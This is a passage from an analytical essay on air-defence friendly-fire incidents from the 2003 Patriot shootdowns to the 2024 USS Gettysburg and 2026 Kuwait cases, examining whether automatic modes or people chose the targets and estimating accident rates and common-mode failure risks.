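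The battery also had a poor view of the airspace. Its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at another battery. The British board found that the crew had trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had learned little about recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed the Tornado's label as the aircraft's path changed. But they believed a missile was coming for them, and waiting would have been dangerous if the label had been right.

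#### The F-16, 25 March

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy battery and fired on it, but nobody was hurt. Ding writes that the pilot destroyed the battery, while Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that he bombed a radar, which fits better with there being no casualties.

This incident shows that a false alarm can be dangerous even before the battery fires. Patriot radars had locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them, and a pilot whose instruments show a lock has good reason to shoot first. Because no Patriot fired, the incident isn't an unintended engagement by a defensive weapon.

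#### The F/A-18, early April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any battery fired, so they ordered the launchers to standby. The computers could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire. According to Hawley, this precaution contributed to the next accident.

Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing fire at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers back to "ready", intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired by itself. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know about the setting or forgot it under pressure.

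The interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist. Near the end of its flight it switched on its seeker, which locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 in the area. The strike killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew at the time what they had hit.

This is the most informative accident of the period for understanding what more automation might do. The officer believed he still had to decide whether to fire, but because of how the system was set, he had already made that decision. The safeguard worked only if everyone remembered which mode the batteries were in.

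#### What the inquiry concluded

The Defense Science Board cautioned that the incidents involved complex chains of failures and that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Besides the IFF problem, it identified two general weaknesses: the lack of a shared picture of the airspace and a largely automatic way of operating. People tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft shared tracks and matched them, but the links were not good enough, and a battery could be "very much alone". Crews had also learned to trust Patriot's software, which operated largely automatically. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but there were nine missiles among 41,000 friendly sorties. According to SpaceNews's summary, the board thought Patriot had too much autonomy.

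Hawley counts 11 engagements, which matches the nine missiles plus the two aircraft. Ding counts 12, apparently because he includes the F-16 incident.

### How Patriot practice changed after 2003

The most drastic change came immediately after the second shootdown, when the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. They now needed permission for each engagement. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

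An accident in 1991 had already shown how much a missed interception can cost. A Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 US soldiers. The software counted time in tenths of a second, and a tiny rounding error in each tenth added up while the computer stayed on. After 100 hours,

0.000000095 s × 3,600,000 tenths ≈ 0.34 s

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar was looking in the wrong place. According to Ding, specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the system for so long without restarting it. A rule that delays firing can also let a missile through, so the right amount of caution depends on how many missiles and how many friendly aircraft are in the air.

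The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to repair the IFF system, set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, connect Patriot batteries better to other sensors and give operators more control. The Army partly addressed the last of these by adding oversight and revising training. The board was relying largely on a successor, the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), for better connections. MEADS was supposed to replace Patriot by about 2015. It would have had three radars per battery to cover all directions, and would have shared data widely with other defences. The United States later decided not to buy MEADS and kept Patriot in service.

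### Phalanx accidents

Phalanx was involved in three accidents, each of which showed a different weakness. In October 1989, during an exercise off the US east coast, the gun on the USS El Paso hit a target drone. As the drone fell towards the sea, the system still classified it as a threat and fired again. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of another ship, the USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a sailor. The gun was aimed at the correct target, but the system had no way to recognise that a friendly ship was behind it.

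In February 1991 Iraq fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles at US and British ships in the Gulf. The battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses a missile's radar. The frigate Jarrett, two to three miles away, had its Phalanx gun in automatic target-acquisition mode. According to a later Pentagon account, the gun locked on to the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit the Missouri and injured nobody. Neither crew could easily have prevented this interaction between the ships' defences once the missiles were in the air.

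The third accident took place in June 1996, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, when the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri was practising against a target that a US Navy A-6 was towing on a long cable. The ship's Phalanx gun tracked the aircraft instead of the target and shot it down. Both airmen ejected and survived. The ship's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire but had not chosen the aircraft as its target. Investigators concluded that he gave the order too early, while the A-6 was still within the gun's engagement zone.

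### Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun went out of control during a live-fire exercise at the Lohatla army training area in South Africa. It swung away from its intended direction while firing and hit soldiers at the neighbouring guns, killing nine and wounding more than a dozen.

The gun could operate under computer control, and early press reports suggested a possible software fault. The South African military's inquiry instead blamed a mechanical failure in which a small pin sheared and let the gun turn past its safety limits. Some engineers outside the inquiry doubted that a mechanical fault alone could explain the accident.

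Lohatla is weak evidence about how computers select targets, because both explanations describe a gun that moved and fired when it should not have. Neither requires the computer to have classified the soldiers as a threat, though writers sometimes present the accident as a robot turning on its crew. The accident is relevant to how much damage these weapons can do, because a rapid-firing gun killed nine people before anyone could react.

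### Malaysia Airlines 17

Automation played little part in the deadliest shootdown of the period. On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed a Malaysian Boeing 777 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board identified the type of missile in 2015. A Dutch-led criminal investigation traced the launcher to a Russian air-defence brigade and the launch site to territory held by pro-Russian separatists. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder in their absence for their part in bringing the launcher there and using it.

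A Buk launcher has its own radar, so its crew can find and attack an aircraft without the separate search radar and command vehicle that normally accompany it. Without them, the crew has a much poorer view of the traffic around the target. The radar helps the crew aim, but people choose the aircraft and launch the missile. Investigators have not publicly established who was in the launcher or what they thought they were shooting at. The usual explanation is that they mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military aircraft, and this seems the most likely.

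The shootdown of MH17 limits what anyone can infer about automation from the Vincennes. Both crews fired on a radar track of an airliner flying its normal route, and neither needed an automatic mode to do so. Height did not protect MH17, which was at 33,000 ft, well above the 25,000 ft that Fogarty had recommended for flights over the Gulf and 1,000 ft above the airspace that Ukraine had closed. The Dutch Safety Board therefore focused its recommendations on getting governments to close airspace over wars and airlines to avoid it.

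### Who chose the target

In this table, "automatic" means that the weapon itself selected the object it shot at, even if a person had ordered it to start firing. The table includes the F-16 pilot, although he was not operating a defensive weapon, because he acted on his aircraft's warning that a Patriot radar had locked on.

| Who chose the target | Accident | What went wrong | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
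| Automatic mode | Iwo Jima, 1989 | Phalanx fired again at a falling drone, with a ship behind it | 1 killed, 1 injured |
| Automatic mode | Missouri, 1991 | Phalanx locked on to another ship's chaff | Ship hit, nobody hurt |
| Automatic mode, after a person's order to fire | Yuugiri, 1996 | Phalanx tracked the towing aircraft | Aircraft lost, crew survived |
| Automatic mode, after a person's order to "ready" | F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot fired at a false track and the interceptor found the aircraft | 1 killed |
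| Person, on correct machine data | Iran Air 655, 1988 | Crew misread or misreported what Aegis showed | 290 killed |
| Person, on a wrong machine label | Tornado, 2003 | Crew approved a shot at a supposed anti-radiation missile | 2 killed |
| Person, on a machine warning | F-16, 2003 | Pilot took a Patriot radar for an enemy one | Radar hit, nobody hurt |
| Person, without an automatic classification | Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Crew probably mistook an airliner for a military aircraft | 298 killed |
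| Probably nobody | Lohatla, 2007 | Gun went out of control, cause disputed | 9 killed |

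## Accidents since 2020

In most of the accidents since 2020, the people who fired had recently come under attack or expected an attack at any moment. The deadliest was in January 2020, when Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner outside Tehran. In the best documented, a US Navy cruiser shot down one of the Navy's own fighters in December 2024, and both crew members survived.

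### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq, and its air defences around Tehran were on alert for American retaliation. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guards crew fired two missiles at a Boeing 737 that had just taken off for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. The crew was using a Tor-M1, a Russian short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle.

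Iran's Civil Aviation Organization set out the causes in its final report of March 2021. The crew had moved the vehicle without realigning it, so every direction on its display was wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran's main airport on a normal route, but it seemed to the operator to be approaching the city from the south-west. He tried to describe the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. The rules forbade him to fire without an answer, but he fired anyway and launched the second missile about half a minute later.

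An alignment error rotates the whole radar picture around the vehicle. Distance, speed and height are unchanged, and an aircraft flying away from the radar still appears to fly away from it. The system therefore measured the airliner's movement correctly but put it in the wrong place on the map. The operator could not have recognised the airliner from its departure route, because his display showed it far from any such route.

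Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. That may explain the first shot, but it explains the second poorly. A Canadian government forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of premeditation. It put much of the blame on the operator's superiors, who had left the airspace open to airliners while they expected an attack.

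Both inquiries describe an operator who chose the target and fired, and neither attributes the shootdown to an automatic mode. But the account of what happened inside the vehicle comes from the Iranian military, which had denied for three days that it had shot the aircraft down.

Bode and Watts, who use Flight 752 as one of their case studies, argue that human control means little unless operators understand how the system works and where it is weak, know the situation around them, and can question the machine's output. The Tor operator had full control over the launch, but this did not help him identify the aircraft, because he did not know his display was wrong and could not reach anyone who might have told him.

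### The frigate Hessen

In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at a US MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Red Sea. The frigate had just arrived there to protect merchant ships from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The German defence ministry said its crew had first asked allied forces whether the drone was theirs, and nobody had claimed it. According to Business Insider, the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

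The ship's operating mode is not public, but people had enough time to make enquiries before it fired, which suggests that a person made the decision in the ordinary way. The crew asked about the unknown track, as a cautious crew should, but still got the wrong answer. Asking allies can identify a drone only if the question reaches whoever is flying it.

### USS Gettysburg

The US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18F over the Red Sea at about 2:25 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, and narrowly missed another with a second missile. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later. The investigation uses Greenwich time, which is three hours behind local time, so some accounts date the accident to 21 December.

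Gettysburg was responsible for the air and missile defence of a group of ships led by the carrier Harry S. Truman. The group had entered the Red Sea a week before. On the evening of the accident, Truman's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen for the first time, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles earlier than Gettysburg's crew had expected.

#### What the crew did not know

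Three systems should have shown the crew which aircraft were friendly: IFF; Link 16, a data network on which aircraft broadcast their own position and identity; and the Cooperative Engagement Capability, which combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's study of the investigation, reports that all three had known faults when the ship deployed. In the week before the accident, the watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 IFF failures a day, where the design allows for none. Five more occurred in the last five hours, and the crew did not report them to the strike group.

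The investigation, as quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, lists out-of-date IFF data, coded replies that did not appear on the display, and replies that the computer did not match with the shared radar picture. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16 was down from about 18:00 to just after 21:00, and that the crew falsely believed IFF and Link 16 were both working properly when they fired.

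Gettysburg and the carrier Truman had little practice working together. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. Gettysburg took no part in planning the strike. According to Shukla, its crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the fighters defending the group.

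The watch in the ship's combat information centre then changed, and the new operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). Around the same time, one of the ship's helicopters came in to land, and the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

By 21:51 the carrier had recovered all the aircraft from the strike. Two patrols of fighters, some tankers and the radar aircraft were still in the air, but people on Gettysburg thought every friendly aircraft had landed. A report that the strike aircraft were back may have led them to believe that all aircraft were, although the public accounts do not establish this.

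#### The minutes around the shots

Shukla's chronology gives this sequence:

- 23:23: Gettysburg's radar detects two tracks. The captain, the tactical action officer and the officer handling air defence are involved in the decision.
- 23:24: someone announces over the radio that the ship is engaging the first track, and it fires an SM-2 missile in what the crew believes is self-defence.
- About 40 seconds later: the ship fires a second SM-2 at the jet behind.

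Air Force Times puts the two shots a little later, at 23:25 and 23:26. The ship's displays showed the jets as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

The first jet was a tanker on its way back to the carrier. It was passing 2,000 ft at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The crew saw the launch and assumed the missile was meant for a Houthi drone. They ejected when it turned towards them, just before it hit. The crew of the second jet, about five nautical miles behind, had seen the explosion. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept flying while the weapons officer watched a second missile's motor burn out. That missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

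Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's watch officer gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

Neither the Navy's summary nor the press accounts give the mode the ship's Aegis system was in. The radio announcement and the inquiry's focus on the captain's decision make an automatic launch very unlikely. The system showed two friendly aircraft as unknown, and people decided they were missiles.

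#### Why "unknown" looked like "missile"

An unidentified track is only strong evidence of a missile if IFF is working. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 friendly aircraft and 100 missiles approach a ship over a long campaign:

| | Friendly aircraft shown as unknown | Missiles shown as unknown | What an unknown track probably is |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF misses 1 friendly aircraft in 100 | 10 | 100 | A missile, by 10 to 1 |
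| IFF misses 1 friendly aircraft in 2 | 500 | 100 | A friendly aircraft, by 5 to 1 |

The screen shows the same symbol in both rows. A crew that believes IFF is working will read it as in the first row, and will have even less reason to doubt that reading if it also thinks every friendly aircraft has landed. This differs from the usual automation bias because Gettysburg's crew gave too much weight to something the machine had failed to display.

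The first jet's speed and height were some evidence that it was not a missile. It was flying at 300 knots (about 154 m/s), roughly half the speed of a typical subsonic anti-ship missile, and hundreds of metres higher than a sea-skimming one. But an aircraft coming in to land is low, descending and heading towards ships, as an attacker may be. The Tornado lost in 2003 was also descending towards its base.

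#### The Navy's findings

Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information he had. They also wrote that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators blamed people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, not speaking up and relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

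The strike group used "command by negation", under which a ship may act unless a superior stops it. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports a finding that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. It also quotes the inquiry's view that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the accident. So although the captain had only a minute or two, speed alone does not explain the accident.

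The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Business Insider reports that the investigation considered it a possible factor, and Task & Purpose quotes a more general reference to "physiological and psychological factors". Neither gives figures for how long the watch team had been awake.

The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), mentions poor joint training, a lack of cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge a mistake firmly enough, but it does not mention the equipment. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem involved software and was "not just a cruiser issue", so The Aviationist's report that no mechanical failure contributed can be true only in a narrow sense. According to TWZ, the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and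 has started 15 training initiatives.

The officer's remark describes a common-mode failure in service. The Navy had sent more than 30 surface warships into these operations, and the IFF flaw affected other ships besides Gettysburg. They did not all shoot at friendly aircraft, because the flaw became dangerous only in combination with other conditions, such as a crew that believed no friendly aircraft were in the air. Such a flaw is hard to notice because a ship can operate with it for months without an accident.

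Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, had given a more damning account months before the release. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he writes that the ship's command software sometimes held up IFF replies, the positions that aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from the operators who identify radar signals, and that the Navy's engineers had not told the crew about these faults. According to Eyer, one operator had received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar picture. He says another had recognised the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of saying it aloud, and the message got stuck.

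Eyer relied on unnamed sources, so his details call for caution. The investigation supports his broad outline, including the IFF faults and the reduced radar coverage. His claim that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 is harder to reconcile with Shukla's chronology, in which all the fighters had working links at takeoff, although the jet's link could have failed later.

#### Two shots with people in control

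The earlier formula for damage potential also works for a crew that approves each shot. On Gettysburg the shots came about 40 seconds apart (t), and nobody above the ship ordered a stop for almost 300 seconds (T), so

T/t ≈ 300/40 ≈ 7

The ship had plenty of missiles and at least three friendly aircraft on its radar, so the number of targets limits the estimate to about three. It fired at two. Public accounts do not explain why it did not fire at the third, but its crew may have recognised the mistake before anyone on the carrier intervened.

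The crew approved both wrong shots on the same false belief, and approved the second before the result of the first had changed anyone's mind, so human approval did not limit the failure to one shot. An automatic mode could have fired both missiles sooner, but the slower human process did not save the second jet. The pilot's manoeuvre may have saved it, and the missile's motor also ran out of fuel just before the missile passed the jet.

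### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three US F-15E fighters were shot down shortly after 7 a.m. Kuwait time on 2 March 2026, during the US campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences in a statement quoted in JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says*. It said the mistake occurred during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident, and that an investigation was under way.

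Central Command's statement does not specify the weapon. Many readers took "air defences" to mean a missile battery, but later press reports named a Kuwaiti fighter as the shooter. The statement and these reports need not conflict, since fighters are part of a country's air defence. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*, a later report about one of the airmen, mentions Kuwaiti friendly fire but does not specify the weapon either.

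It matters which version is right, because the case could easily become a standard example of the danger of autonomous weapons. Losing three aircraft in one incident is what one would expect if a fast automatic battery misclassified them. If a fighter pilot fired, a person chose the targets, although the pilot may have relied on a controller or a faulty identification signal. Nothing in the public accounts points to an automatic mode. Until an inquiry finds otherwise, the incident is evidence of how easily allies can confuse each other's aircraft under attack, and it provides very little evidence about defensive autonomous weapons.

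Identification was also harder in Kuwait than it was for Gettysburg, whose crew was looking for missiles and drones. Because Iranian aircraft were present, recognising a track as a crewed jet would not have shown that it was friendly.

### Shots at suspected drones

On 28 September 2025, soldiers at the Borris training area in Denmark fired 43 shots at what they believed was a drone. Unexplained drone sightings over Danish and Norwegian sites had made the armed forces nervous. The Danish military says the soldiers fired at 8:20 p.m., about ten minutes after an airliner had passed over, and its chief of defence denied that anyone had fired at a crewed aircraft.

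*'They just shot at a plane'* (sUAS News, 2026) describes evidence from the broadcaster TV2 that contradicts that timing. A Widerøe Dash 8 passenger aircraft crossed the area at 2,800 m between 8:06 and 8:07 p.m. At 8:09 a local resident texted that soldiers had just shot at a plane, and other witnesses heard gunfire well before 8:20.

The text message is good evidence that there were shots by 8:09, because its timestamp does not depend on anyone's memory. It is weaker evidence about the target, since the witness could not see what the soldiers were aiming at. It is plausible but unproven that the soldiers misidentified the airliner. The police were still investigating in July 2026, and nothing in the published account suggests that an automated weapon was involved.

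Two incidents in west Texas in February 2026 involved a counter-drone laser. According to press reports, US border officers used it against what turned out to be a party balloon, and the military later used it to bring down a US Customs and Border Protection drone. Nobody was hurt. It is unclear how the laser was controlled, and people reportedly decided to use it, so these incidents are also weak evidence about machines choosing targets.

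### Who knew what the target was

| Case | System and mode | Machine's part | People's part | Harm | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 752, January 2020 | Tor-M1, operator fired | Display rotated by over 100 degrees | Failed to realign it, fired without permission | 176 killed | Human error, lost communications |
| Hessen, February 2024 | Ship's missiles, mode not public | Radar fault made the missiles miss | Fired after allies did not claim the drone | None | Ministry confirmed the target was not hostile |
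| Gettysburg, December 2024 | Aegis with SM-2, mode not public | Showed friendly jets as unknown | Took them for missiles and fired twice | One jet lost, crew survived | Captain's decision wrong, many contributing failures |
| Borris, September 2025 | Soldiers' weapons | None known | Possibly took an airliner for a drone | None reported | Military denies it, police inquiry open in July 2026 |
| Texas, February 2026 | Counter-drone laser, mode unclear | Unclear | Decided to use the laser | One US drone lost | No full public finding |
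| Kuwait, March 2026 | Disputed, reportedly a fighter | Unknown | Kuwaiti forces took US jets for enemies | Three jets lost, crews survived | Friendly fire acknowledged |

None of these cases clearly shows a machine choosing a target on its own. The Kuwait case comes closest, but only if a battery in automatic mode fired and the reports that a fighter did are wrong. Ukraine has fielded AI-guided interceptor drones and automated gun turrets, but no official inquiry into either type of weapon engaging the wrong target has been made public. The lack of public inquiries is only slightly reassuring, because accidents near the front could easily stay secret or go unnoticed.

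In nearly every case, someone other than the shooter knew what the target was. Tehran's air traffic controllers knew about the airliner, and the US forces that operated the Reaper knew where it was. The crews of the jets approaching Truman had already spoken to its controllers. Eyer writes that at least one person on the carrier said over the air-defence radio that the target was friendly, but she did not get through to the people who were about to fire.

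More automation could help or harm here. An automatic weapon with Gettysburg's faulty data might well have fired at the same jets, and sooner. But according to Eyer, the ship's missile system automatically sends an IFF query before every launch and blocks the launch if it gets a valid friendly reply. He says the software faults kept that reply from reaching the part of the system that would have stopped the shot.

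## What the accident record says about future rates

Patriot's accident rate in the 2003 invasion of Iraq depends heavily on whether it is measured per engagement or per flight. Two of the 11 engagements by US batteries hit friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army considered this 18% rate unacceptable. An officer who had led a Patriot task force in Israel during the war counted flights instead. In Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, he cited more than 15,800 sorties over Iraq by mid-April and claimed a success rate of about 99.8%, although two losses in 15,800 sorties is a success rate of about 99.99%.

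Commanders can use accidents as a share of engagements to judge how far to trust a launch, and pilots can use accidents as a share of sorties to judge how dangerous one flight is.

### The Patriot rate on each basis

The Defense Science Board published enough figures to calculate the 2003 rate in several ways:

| Basis | Exposure | Rate for two wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US batteries | 11 | 1 in 5.5 (18%) |
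| Days of service by one battery | Up to 62 batteries × 30 days = 1,860 | 1 in 930 |
| Friendly sorties | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft | About 60 × 41,000 = 2.5 million | About 1 in 1.2 million |
| Hours in automatic mode | Not public | Unknown |

The fourth row is calculated as if every sortie passed every battery once. Most sorties probably never came near most batteries, but a battery could also track the same aircraft several times. The board says only that, with millions of possible observations, even a very unlikely failure could lead to an accident.

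The last row matters most for supervised weapons, but its numerator would need to exclude the shot at the Tornado, which the crew approved. Only the shot that hit the F/A-18 came from the automatic mode.

The 18% is high partly because few Iraqi missiles threatened the areas that Patriot was defending. Suppose Patriot had engaged 900 such missiles instead of nine and had still shot at two friendly aircraft. The share of wrong engagements would have dropped to 2 in 902, or 0.2%, but friendly pilots would have been in just as much danger.

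Two accidents are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If accidents occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for the average number in a campaign of this size runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. The true rate could therefore be several times higher or lower than the one in the table.

### The US Navy in the Red Sea

In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the head of the Navy's surface forces, listed what his ships had fired at Houthi targets in 15 months. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired In Ongoing Red Sea* gives the totals as 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6 missiles, 20 missiles of two other types and 160 rounds from five-inch guns. McLane also said ships fired about two rounds per incoming missile. That suggests roughly 380/2 = 190 engagements, and the two shots that Gettysburg fired at friendly jets are about 1% of that number.

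This figure is uncertain. Excluding the gun rounds would leave about 110 engagements and a rate of 1.8%. The Navy also says it engaged more than 400 drones and missiles, which would give a rate of at most 0.5%, but that total includes targets engaged by aircraft and submarines. Counting Gettysburg's two shots as one accident, since both came from the same mistaken belief, would halve all of these rates. The published figures do not include the number of friendly flights near the ships, so we can't calculate a rate comparable to Patriot's 1 in 20,500.

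Patriot crews in Iraq and the Navy in the Red Sea each made two wrong engagements. The rate fell from 18% in Iraq to about 1% in the Red Sea because the Navy had many more targets, while the Patriot crews had only nine real missiles to shoot at. The Red Sea crews also chose their targets with the help of Aegis, so their figure is not a rate for an automatic mode.

A single ship's record is even weaker evidence of future rates. Yeni Safak's *USS Carney had 51 engagements with Houthi targets in Red Sea* quotes Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin as saying that the destroyer had 51 engagements in six months. The Carney is not known to have fired at a friendly aircraft. But if each engagement carried a 1% risk of doing so, a ship would still have about a 60% chance of completing 51 engagements without such an accident.

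### What is missing from the record

Armed forces find it hard to hide an accident that destroys an aircraft, but near misses often stay secret. Air Force Times reports that Gettysburg's targeting of a third jet came out only in the investigation a year later. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of "close calls" from the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot's automatic mode misclassified tracks. Nobody has published a count of them. The Defense Science Board's full report on 2003 is classified.

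Near misses would be valuable because there are probably many more of them than hits. If one wrong label in 20 leads to a hit, two hits would imply about 40 wrong labels, and 40 events would be enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about two.

Years in service are a particularly misleading denominator because crews rarely switch on the automatic modes. Suppose, for illustration, that 850 Phalanx guns had each served 30 years, for a total of 25,500 gun-years. The gun's three well-known accidents would then amount to one per 8,500 gun-years. If the guns had spent 1% of that time in automatic mode, the rate would be one per 85 gun-years of automatic operation. A navy that planned to leave its guns in automatic mode for months would need the second figure.

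Most of the service time was also peacetime. *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles* (Task & Purpose, 2025) cites Bryan Clark, a retired naval officer at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, as saying that the Navy used more air-defence missiles in those 15 months than in all the years since the 1991 Gulf War. If he is right, ships were firing at more than 26 times the earlier monthly average. The low number of accidents over three mostly quiet decades is therefore weak evidence about the accident rate in a year like 2024.

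However, the accident rates for Patriot in 2003 and for the Red Sea probably overstate the average for wartime use. People calculate rates for these campaigns because accidents happened there, and a campaign without an accident rarely gets a public inquiry. The rates may still understate how often the weapons misidentify friendly aircraft, since most such errors end without a shot.

### Many accidents and no war

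None of the known accidents since 1988 started a war. To see how much comfort this offers, suppose that there have been 20 unintended engagements, that each had the same chance p of leading to war, and that they did not affect each other. (The 20 is a round number for illustration.) The chance of getting through all of them without a war is (1 − p)²⁰. A common way to set an upper bound is to find the p at which such luck would have a chance of only 5%:

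(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So 20 accidents without a war are compatible with a chance of up to about 14% per accident. The next table shows what different values of p would mean:

| True chance that an accident leads to war | Chance of no war in 20 accidents | Chance of at least one war in 50 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 5% |
| 1% | 82% | 39% |
| 5% | 36% | 92% |
| 14% | 5% | More than 99% |

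A clean record is likely in both of the first two rows, but the risk from 50 more accidents is about eight times higher in the second. We can't tell which row is right from the number of accidents, so we need evidence about how governments behave after a shootdown.

The calculation also treats all 20 accidents as equally dangerous, which makes the upper bound too low. Many of the real accidents were friendly fire, such as a navy shooting down its own jet, and gave rival governments no reason to retaliate. If only three of the 20 had hit another country's people during a confrontation, the upper bound would be 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%.

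The record is even less informative about automatic modes. In the four documented accidents between 1989 and 2003 in which an automatic mode clearly selected the target, the weapon hit its own side or an ally. There is no public case of a rival government having to decide how to respond to a shot at a target that an automatic mode selected, so the record sets no bound on how dangerous that would be.

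### How accidents grow with numbers

If accidents are independent of each other, the expected number is

weapons × hours of exposure per weapon × accidents per hour

and ten times as many weapons in the same conditions will have ten times as many accidents. A fleet that expects 0.1 accidents a year has about a 10% chance of at least one. A fleet ten times larger expects one a year and has a 63% chance of at least one. This is a reasonable model for weapons that have little to do with each other, such as protection systems on tanks in different places or guns on ships in different seas.

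Weapons that operate close together can also cause accidents jointly. Neighbouring Patriot radars produced tracks of missiles that did not exist, and the Jarrett's gun fired at chaff that the Missouri had launched. N weapons form N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, so going from 10 weapons to 100 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that hidden interactions can create feedback loops that operators do not know exist. Scharre notes that a complex system can interact with its surroundings in too many ways for anyone to test them all.

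The pair count can easily exaggerate the danger, however, because most pairs of weapons never come within range of each other. If each of 100 weapons has six neighbours close enough to interfere with it, there are 100 × 6/2 = 300 pairs that matter, and that number grows in proportion to the number of weapons as long as each still has six neighbours. The steeper growth of the full pair count applies when an army packs more weapons into the same airspace or connects them all to one data network.

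The number of opportunities for an accident depends on air traffic as well as the number of weapons. The Defense Science Board got its figure of "millions" by multiplying batteries by flights. If an army had ten times as many batteries and ten times as many aircraft and drones in the same area, it would have 100 times as many encounters in which something could go wrong.

#### When the weapons share a flaw

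Common-mode failures break the assumption of independence and make a good safety record much less informative. If 100 weapons each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, the expected number of failures is one a year, whether the weapons fail independently or all together from a shared cause.

| | Failures independent | One shared flaw that affects all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical year | None, one or two failures | No failures |
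| Chance of ten or more failures in a year | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of 20 years without any failure | About 2 in a billion | 82% |

If failures were independent, 20 years without an accident among 100 weapons would show that the 1% estimate was far too high. But if the weapons share a flaw, those 2,000 weapon-years provide no more evidence than 20 years with a single weapon. An air force could reasonably conclude that its batteries were safe, then lose many aircraft in an afternoon because the same flaw affected all of them.

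Real systems fall between these extremes, as with the identification flaw that Gettysburg shared with other US warships. But anyone who adds up years of service across identical weapons and treats the total as independent experience will be too confident.

### Would people do better?

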